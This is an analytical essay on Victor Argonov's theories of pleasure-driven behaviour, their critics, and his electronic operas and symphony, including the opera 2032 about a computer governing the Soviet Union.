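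The totalitarian model has practical advantages, such as ruling out foolish choices and organising very long projects. Argonov admits that a ruler could also make slaves who enjoy obeying, or program people purely to suffer. He nevertheless thinks the worst regimes would not last. States that pursue mad goals would fall behind their rivals. Citizens who can still think would notice that their programming shortens their lives, much as the organisation of a beehive shortens the lives of its workers, and a state that suppresses such thoughts would also suppress its own science. Argonov admits that a single world state would lack the important check of competition with rivals. In that case he relies instead on the rulers' own wish to live longer, which requires scientific progress.

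That fallback is weak because it gives rulers a reason to keep some scientists but no reason to treat anybody else well. Argonov also complains that Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* overlooks automation and artificial intelligence, but the same point counts against his own argument, because if machines can do the research, a regime can have science without citizens who think for themselves.

The danger he takes most seriously applies under either model. Research that makes greater pleasure possible might also make worse suffering possible, and criminals or states could then inflict pain without limit. Argonov says that the possibility of even isolated cases calls into question the ethics of all work on controlling comfort. In response, he offers only the hope that someone will invent protection for individuals and that humanity will become more rational. By his own formula, one victim held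 at an extremely negative $q$ for a very long time could outweigh a great many pleasant lives, so a forecast that most people will be happy does not settle whether the technology is worth having.

### The postulates of 2014

The 2008 article assumes that people pursue comfort. In the 2014 paper, Argonov says he does not claim to prove this, but tries to state it in a falsifiable form. His first "meta-postulate" is that pleasure has a neural correlate, so researchers can measure it in the brain. His second is that they can also distinguish deliberate from unconscious behaviour there. Both follow from materialism as he defines it. If either is wrong, he says, nobody can test the rest.

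The four postulates are these:

1. A single physical quantity, $q$, determines everything a conscious organism does deliberately. The organism either seeks the highest $q$ or only avoids negative $q$, and experiments must decide which.
2. This quantity is the neural correlate of pleasure. Argonov lists this separately because some other quantity might turn out to control behaviour.
3. It has a similar physical nature in all possible conscious creatures.
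4. The intellect treats utility, $Q$, as its main goal, and a better forecast of $Q$ raises $q$ now, as it does in the dog.

Argonov believes that materialism entails the third. He reasons that if dopamine were pleasure in one animal and opioids were pleasure in another, no physical fact would correspond to the two feeling alike. This does not follow, because the two animals might share a pattern of activity, or the two chemicals might play the same role in each brain, and either similarity would be a physical fact.

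If experiments confirmed them, the postulates would form the basis of a new science that Argonov calls hedodynamics, a quantitative theory of behaviour and social development. He concedes that it would add almost nothing to the study of wild animals, because natural selection already explains what they enjoy. It would become useful once a species could redesign itself. In his speculative account, a bacterium pursues one fixed good, such as being well fed, and evolution then gave complex animals many separate pleasures to pursue. Beings who can program their own needs would go back to controlling $q$ directly.

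### Growing bodies or long lives

Neuroscientists do not yet know whether comfort depends on a total, such as the amount of some substance in the brain, or on an average, such as its concentration. According to Argonov, what happens next depends on the answer.

If happiness depends on a total, a bigger brain can be happier, with no obvious limit. Individuals would compete for matter and energy, and Argonov expects these conflicts to be more violent than today's struggles over money or natural resources. The population would shrink while the survivors grew, perhaps until a few giant beings had divided up the universe. Minds might avoid fighting by merging, if they could do so without destroying one another. Argonov calls this the extensive scenario.

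If comfort depends on a concentration, it will eventually reach a physical maximum. After that, only a longer life can raise utility, as in the example of everyone at comfort 10. Argonov expects people in this intensive scenario to program themselves for peaceful work in medicine, security and energy production, since fighting would risk an early death and extra resources would not lengthen life proportionally.

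The link between brain chemistry and war is the most original idea in the paper, but its prediction of peace holds only for a time. Extra resources do little to extend life while people die from accidents and violence. Once people have dealt with those, energy becomes the limit. A being that uses power $P$ and has a store of energy $E$ can live for a time $E/P$, so doubling its energy doubles its lifespan, and the motive for conflict returns. Argonov already gives the premises for this in the 2008 article, where he says that limited resources will remain a rational ground for conflict and that the universe will one day run out of usable energy.

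It is unclear which scenario the evidence favours, because nobody has found $q$. Argonov reviews several candidates. Sergey Murik proposed that pleasure corresponds to a stronger electrical charge across neurons' membranes, normally about −70 millivolts, and displeasure to a weaker one. Since adding neurons does not change the voltage across each of them, his proposal would favour the intensive scenario. Other candidates include the action of opioids on particular receptors and how well nourished the cells are. Argonov guesses that pleasure indicates the general health of a neural system, which leaves open the choice between totals and averages.

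### Does pleasure drive behaviour?

Bertrand Russell objected that the pleasure principle is a truism. If "pleasure" just means whatever an animal strives for, no observation could show that animals strive for anything else. Argonov answers by distinguishing the feeling, the brain state that goes with it, and the behaviour, which the truism conflates. Researchers could find the brain state by asking people how they feel, then see whether it predicts what they do.

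This is the right answer, and it makes the principle a real hypothesis. Argonov does not keep to it completely, because two of his definitions still refer to behaviour. His 2014 glossary defines pleasure as a measure of how desirable a state is, and in 2008 he defined discomfort as a state the organism tries to interrupt.

The separation also makes it possible to test the hypothesis against evidence, some of which poses a problem for it. In 2008 Argonov reported that stimulating the human equivalents of the rats' "pleasure centres" produced joy, satisfaction and erotic feelings. By 2014, drawing on the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and others, he had changed his mind and reported that stimulating these areas, or taking drugs that act on dopamine, drives behaviour strongly but does not give very strong pleasure. Dopamine seems to have more to do with wanting a thing than with liking it. Liking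 seems to depend more on opioids, and Berridge located two small "hotspots" for it, one of them about a cubic millimetre.

Argonov uses this to look for $q$ in a more likely place, but it also threatens his first two postulates. If one system makes animals act and another makes them feel good, the quantity that controls behaviour may not be pleasure. He could reply with his suggestion that dopamine represents an estimate of future pleasure, which would make it part of the forecast of $Q$. But a rat that has pressed a lever a thousand times for little pleasure ought to have lowered its estimate. Argonov could say that such pressing is compulsive and not deliberate, but that would save the postulates only if researchers had an independent way to recognise deliberate action. Otherwise, any behaviour that failed to maximise pleasure would count as not deliberate, and Russell's objection would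 apply again.

The finding also changes the wirehead problem, because the danger may be a device that people cannot stop wanting but do not much enjoy.

It is also not obvious that people maximise a lifetime total of comfort, since they smoke, climb mountains and die for their children. Argonov explains sacrifice by saying that an altruist's comfort rises when they learn that others are better off. This may often be true, but assuming it in every case would make the theory irrefutable. The formula also ranks 700 years at comfort 1 above 60 years at comfort 10, by 700 to 600, though many thoughtful people would prefer the shorter life.

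Postulate 1 raises another difficulty. If experiments showed that organisms only avoid negative comfort, then people who had abolished their own suffering might be content to stay as they were and have no drive to extend their lives.

Argonov allows that not everyone will follow the utilitarian calculation. His 2014 argument requires only that some people with enough power pursue the best strategy. Selection might support the forecast better than psychology does. Once ageing is optional, people who care about staying alive, for whatever reason, will tend to outlive those who do not. Unless the others have more children, these people will come to make up most of the population. Argonov applies similar reasoning to states but does not develop it for individuals.

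### Pearce's programme and a Russian critic

The British philosopher David Pearce, whom Argonov cites in both papers, had already argued for a similar future in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995). He predicted that genetic engineering and nanotechnology would abolish suffering in all sentient life over the next thousand years or so. Pearce regards wireheading as a legitimate choice, but only one of many. He expects "gradients of bliss", in which people still feel better or worse and act accordingly, but never feel bad. Argonov's graded scheme is nearly the same, except that he would keep some unpleasant sensations if they helped people survive.

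Argonov and Pearce differ more in their aims. Argonov says he is estimating what will happen, while Pearce also makes a moral case that removing suffering is especially urgent. In Argonov's formula, a year at −5 and a year at +5 cancel out. His self-interested planners would have no particular reason to help suffering animals, a central concern for Pearce. Pearce calls the idea that people pursue happiness a "trite everyday rule of thumb" and denies that it is a universal law, so evidence that wanting and liking can diverge does little damage to his programme. It does more damage to Argonov's programme, which depends on that law.

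Andrey Kraynov, a philosopher in Saratov, criticises this tradition without mentioning Argonov. *The ethics of transhumanism as the quintessence of hedonistic ideas* (Kraynov, 2025) treats transhumanism as ancient Greek hedonism with better technology. Kraynov finds the wish to escape pain natural, but he is much harsher about Pearce's methods, which he lists as drugs, electrical stimulation and genetic engineering. He calls them "fascist" because they impose happiness by force. That fairly describes Argonov's totalitarian model, but not the liberal one, and Pearce presents even wireheading as a matter of personal freedom.

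Kraynov also warns that every pleasure is balanced by suffering, so people who get rid of all suffering may lose pleasure too. He gives no evidence for this balance, and Pearce points to a small number of people who are cheerful, or even euphoric, for very long periods. A better objection comes from Kraynov's discussion of Plato and Aristotle, who connected pleasure with activity. Argonov assumes throughout that a machine can detach the pleasure of solving a problem and attach it to sweeping a floor, but it cannot do this if part of that pleasure consists in solving the problem.

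### Argonov and the goals of AI systems

An English translation of the 2008 article on the web forum LessWrong has an introduction by the translator, who connects the article with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The translator proposes that humanity must think about aligning its own drives as well as its machines. Argonov does not make this argument in the article, and another copy of the translation appears without the introduction. LessWrong put a notice on the post saying that it did not quite meet the bar for new users.

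Argonov argues that people with good lives have a reason to go on living that does not depend on instinct. The translator also says that pessimists overlook "the survival instinct", which misstates this argument.

Argonov says little about artificial intelligence in the two papers. He reports Kosarev's view that the programming of needs will develop alongside AI and the merging of people with machines, and adds that a cyborg would need sensations, will and emotions of its own. He does not say what an AI system should value. His third postulate applies to every possible conscious creature, so the postulates would cover a conscious machine. They imply that it would seek its own pleasure and a long life, though he does not draw that conclusion. They imply nothing about a machine without feelings.

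## Electronic operas and other music

In 2007, a year before his first article on pleasure, Argonov released *2032: Legend of a Lost Future*, an opera in which a computer that may or may not have feelings governs the Soviet Union. It was released under the name Victor Argonov Project, a group he founded. He also co-founded the group Complex Numbers, and Wikimedia Commons credits him as composer and lyricist. The two groups overlap. They have shared a lead singer, and the Complex Numbers website carries the Project's opera.

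That singer, who performs as Ariel, joined the Project in 2003 and Complex Numbers in 2004. Wikimedia Commons' *Category:Ariel (vocalist)* lists her as a former member who spent 16 years with Argonov. Yelena Yakovets, an actress from Vladivostok, has also sung with the Project since 2003.

"Electronic opera" is the project's own label. The description on Wikimedia Commons' *Category:Complex Numbers (musical group): 2032* places the work in the tradition of *Jesus Christ Superstar*, the Soviet rock opera *Juno and Avos*, and *The War of the Worlds*. Like a rock opera, it has characters who tell a story in arias and sung dialogue set to popular music. It also has spoken scenes and instrumental numbers. Argonov's arrangements are electronic, whereas rock operas rely on guitars and a live drummer. They mostly use a straight dance beat, and their styles range from techno-pop and late disco to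 new age. Some arias work as separate songs, but others make little sense outside the plot.

The same description calls *2032* the first large Russian vocal work built on rhythmic electronic music, "as far as is known". The Russian text has "as far as we know", so this is probably the group's own claim.

### The Soviet Union in 2032

The opera has 32 tracks and lasts about 89 minutes. In the English libretto on the Complex Numbers website, history changes course in 1985, when the Communist Party elects Grigory Romanov, a real Soviet politician, as General Secretary instead of Mikhail Gorbachev. The Soviet Union recovers and grows. Mongolia and northern Afghanistan join it, and a socialist confederation forms in the Middle East.

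The computer is ASGU, the Universal Automated System of Governance. Its fictional history also starts with a real person, the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov, whose institute in Kiev begins work on it in the 1960s to improve economic planning. A later General Secretary, Nikolai Plotnikov, helps complete it in 2019. After it is connected to the state information network in 2028, it transforms how the country is governed.

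The congress scene takes place on 23 July 2032 and alternates between a conference hall and a Kremlin office. In the hall, General Secretary Anatoly Milinevsky opens the congress with a speech about the past, and ASGU then presents its programme for the next thirty years. In the office, while ASGU is still giving this report, Milinevsky tells it that he disagrees. ASGU is surprised to see him there, and he answers that he has already heard the report.

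ASGU wants to take direct control of most of the country's production, which would let the state partly abolish money and trade. "Certain conservative circles" have opposed this before. In an aside during Milinevsky's speech, ASGU remarks on the deputies' interesting faces (the libretto adds a smiley) and predicts that they will vote unanimously and without debate, because the vote is a formality.

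Milinevsky objects that the programme contains only technical advances and gives people no opportunity for moral growth. ASGU calls this an absurd leftover from the Enlightenment and says that labour productivity is the measure of a society's development. Milinevsky replies that someone who lives to work differs from someone who sits back and watches a machine do everything. ASGU says it will not take away any work that people enjoy. When he asks how many people will become deadbeats, ASGU replies that it doesn't quite understand the word.

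Both positions have roots in Soviet ideology, which promised both abundance through machinery and a better kind of human being. Both also have gaps. Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. As machines replace workers, hours fall towards zero and the ratio rises without limit, however people spend their time. ASGU's measure is therefore least informative about society under the conditions its programme would create. Milinevsky never explains what moral growth is. The only sign of it he mentions is work, but many people work hard all their lives without becoming morally better.

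The last line could mean that ASGU is missing something about people that any Soviet citizen would understand, or that it is right that "deadbeat" has no use in a country where nobody needs to work. The scene doesn't settle which. ASGU answers faster, but Milinevsky asks the question that its programme leaves out. Neither considers reprogramming people to enjoy useful work, the solution in Argonov's article of the following year.

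The Commons description also presents the opera as neutral, neither a utopia nor an anti-utopia: "There is no propaganda for or against, there is only a problem." Socialism provides the atmosphere, much as a fantasy novel can have a medieval setting without its author wanting to return to the Middle Ages. According to the description, the problem is a clash between an unattainable Christian ideal of universal love and rational economic goals. ASGU fits the economic side well, but Milinevsky is a weaker fit for the Christian ideal, at least at the congress, where he talks about work and not love.

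A third main character, Svetlana Limaeva, brings love into the story. Ariel sings both Svetlana and the computer ASGU, opposite Vitaliy Trofimenko as Milinevsky. The smaller roles include programmers, radio listeners and the head of a hospital ward. Later tracks include "Revolution", "Provocation", "Hospital" and "Choice", and the last is "Distant Light". Commons lists nuclear war, nuclear winter and cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) among the opera's subjects. The quarrel over economic policy appears to give way to a catastrophe, but the description does not include the ending.

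Commons also lists consciousness and the philosophy of mind as subjects. According to an interview with the Russian news site vz.ru, quoted on the Internet Archive's page for a later opera, *The Little Mermaid*, the mermaid clearly has consciousness, unlike ASGU. This could mean that ASGU has none, or only that the matter is unclear. Argonov's later test for machine consciousness could not settle the question, because ASGU can already lecture Milinevsky on the errors of the Enlightenment, which it must have learned about from people.

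The opera is better evidence of which questions interested Argonov than of whether he agreed with either character. A drama with two sides needs good arguments on both, so a writer may give one to a character he thinks is wrong. By 2007 Argonov was already asking what people would do once machines did the work, and whether a machine that talks well has an inner life. He returned to both questions in his papers.

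### A symphony built to rule

Complex Numbers' *Rethinking Progress* describes a work without characters, apart from its closing song. Argonov calls it a symphony. It has four instrumental parts and a song, and comes with a video in which his text tells the story of people and technology over images by other artists. Every part runs at 120 beats a minute, which makes each four-beat measure last two seconds:

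| Part | Style | Measures | Seconds | Period in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Constructing the Environment | Techno | 192 | 384 | The industrial age |
| 2. Constructing Information | Games-console music | 192 | 384 | The 1980s to the 2020s |
| 3. Constructing Sensations | Pixel music | 192 | 384 | The 2030s and 2040s |
| 4. Constructing the Evolution | Trance | 192 | 384 | The 2050s onwards |
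| 5. Beyond the Line | All four, mainly trance | 256 | 512 | A single night |

The total is 1,024 measures and 2,048 seconds, both powers of two, or just over 34 minutes.

The melodies also follow rules. Argonov uses nine themes and only five chord progressions, and gives each progression a colour and a meaning. He uses the two most common progressions, "blue" and "green", for simple emotions. He borrowed the other three from existing works to express more complex emotions. The main contrast is between the tense "blue" and "magenta" harmonies and the romantic "orange" one, rather than between themes as in a classical sonata. One theme returns in all the parts.

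The text of the video, also published by Complex Numbers, begins with an age that pursued "progress for the sake of progress" and treated people as a means to it. People learned to fly, but by the 1970s larger ambitions, such as travel between planets, had stalled. Computers then offered another world to escape into. The internet became "a communist anarchy of a kind", where people created things for pleasure. In the text's version of the 2020s, governments introduce a basic income because technology companies profit from users with free time.

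In the 2040s, scientists find the neural correlate of consciousness, in Argonov's strict sense of the term. A device can then copy a state from one creature to another, which lets people see ultraviolet as an ant does. Researchers find similar structures in plants and even in lifeless objects, an idea close to Argonov's single-electron hypothesis.

Volunteers then try the extremes of experience. The greatest possible happiness is stable for minutes, but the greatest possible suffering is physically unstable, and cells either leave the state at once or die. The narrator says humanity was lucky. Argonov had been troubled in 2008 by the danger of unlimited suffering. The story removes the worst of that danger by inventing a convenient fact about cells, which is no reason to think real brains work this way.

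By the 2050s many people have the device implanted. Its safeguards allow long, strong euphoria only when the user is also friendly, helpful or ready to work. Users still look for shocks, sharing recordings of dying patients, crime victims and hunted animals. Because the safeguards protect them from suffering themselves, they feel what the text calls "euphoric compassion". A wish to save every sentient being spreads through the population. To prevent a breakdown, the safeguards switch on the state of greatest happiness for a few seconds, and people run into the street and forgive their enemies.

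The people in the symphony find a reason to care about suffering animals by accident, while looking for strong sensations on the internet. The self-interested planners in Argonov's papers have no such reason, and the story doesn't explain why anyone should expect it to arise.

The closing song is much less confident in tone than the video. Someone has taken "crystals" out of curiosity and spends a winter night in a state of boundless love, watching rainbow-coloured snow. The singers ask whether to open the same door to everyone. In one verse they mock the "naive myth" that natural is better, and in another they ask, "Would anyone want to go on living once they have touched it?" Argonov tries to answer a similar worry about wireheading with a calculation in his papers, but the song offers no answer. By the end the effect is wearing off, the snow is about to turn white again, and nobody has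 yet invented a way to stay in that state.

### Pixel music

For the third part, Argonov invented a style called pixel music and wrote a synthesizer to produce it. Viewers of pixel art can see the separate squares and the small set of colours, so he thinks listeners to pixel music should be able to hear the separate steps. Musicians often treat chiptune, the sound of 1980s consoles, as the musical counterpart of pixel art, but Argonov thinks the likeness is superficial. A chiptune wave has square steps on an oscilloscope, but listeners hear which frequencies are present and how loud each one is, not the shape of the wave.

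He sets out three principles:

1. The sound consists of pure tones at a limited set of frequencies, at least a few per cent apart.
2. Each tone has only a few possible levels of loudness, with steps of about a decibel or more.
3. Changes happen instantly, at regular moments no less than a twentieth of a second apart.

Most chiptune meets only the second. Its time steps can be as short as a fiftieth of a second, about the shortest people can hear, and its upper frequencies blur into noise.

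Ordinary synthesizers have trouble with the second principle. Suppose a note combines six tones with strengths of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. At half the volume, three of those strengths become fractions, which are not permitted levels. Argonov's Pixel synthesizer, a beta version from December 2016, keeps every tone at a whole number from 0 to 15. It allows only pitches from the standard Western scale and changes them every thirty-second note. At the symphony's tempo that is a sixteenth of a second, so the third principle holds. The second is met more narrowly, since the step from 15 down to 14 is only about 0.6 decibels.

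This method also lets notes fade in a way that chiptune can't. In Argonov's imitation of a harpsichord, the lowest tone starts at a volume of 15 and the ones above it at 8, 5, 3 and so on. As the note fades, the weakest tones reach zero first, so the high frequencies disappear before the low ones, as they do on a real string.

The hi-hat was the only percussion Argonov could imitate well, because a snare drum covers all frequencies at once and a bass drum changes too quickly. He also departed slightly from his own rules in the finished track, making bass tones about 3 decibels louder than higher tones at the same numbered level to suit human hearing, though he released an uncorrected version too. He accepts that the style may be too experimental to find more than a small audience.

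### The Little Mermaid and shorter works

*The Little Mermaid* took eight years of occasional work, and its makers produced all the sound on a computer, without physical instruments. The Internet Archive page gives no release date. The opera moves Hans Christian Andersen's tale to present-day Russia, where an ordinary man walking by the sea meets a strange mute girl. She follows him and tells him a story about herself that resembles the start of the fairy tale. She isn't human, but as she gets to know people, her story begins to seem odd to her too. She also realises that she could gain more than the prince's love, and that the rest might require an enormous sacrifice.

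The plot borrows from the Soviet science-fiction writers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, whose "progressors" are agents of an advanced civilisation who secretly speed up the development of a backward one. According to the vz.ru interview, the opera is about using technology to transform a living being into an immortal one, and about utilitarian ethics, which judges actions by how much good they do in total. ASGU argues about what is good for other people, whereas the mermaid pursues her own desires in a way that challenges ordinary human morality.

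Commons also has a 24-minute "techno-opera", *We, the 22nd Century*, in a final Russian version dated 5 October 2018. It has the song "Inevitability" in Russian and French, each version about five and a half minutes long and without a date or summary. The latest dated recording on the pages for the composer and the two singers is a 2022 version of the song "The Time Will Come".

### Source files and reception

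The group gives away the materials of its music as well as the finished recordings. *2032* is available in "source code" form under the Creative Commons licence CC BY-SA 4.0, which lets anyone reuse and change the work, even commercially, if they credit it and share the result on the same terms. Commons describes it as the first electronic opera released this way. The files are in a public repository, Complex Numbers' *2032. Легенда о несбывшемся грядущем*, to which the group added audio samples in April 2022. For *Rethinking Progress*, the group has released MIDI files of every part, the instrumental mix of the closing song, and that song's vocals, both raw and edited.

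At least seven other musicians have remixed or covered the songs, according to the Commons pages for Argonov and Ariel, and three of them chose the closing song of *Rethinking Progress*. The pages do not show whether the musicians worked from the released files or from the finished recordings.

The European Southern Observatory (ESO), which runs large telescopes in Chile, offers two pieces from *2032* in its collection of music inspired by space. ESO's *Opera Project 2032, Night* (2016) lasts under a minute and a half, and ESO's *Opera 2032, Dream* (2016) lasts nearly five minutes. Both came to ESO through New Horizons, an online community of Russian musicians whose chair, Igor Kiselev, is an ESO "music ambassador". ESO probably chose them more because of this connection than because of any wider fame. It provides no review or listener count for either piece.
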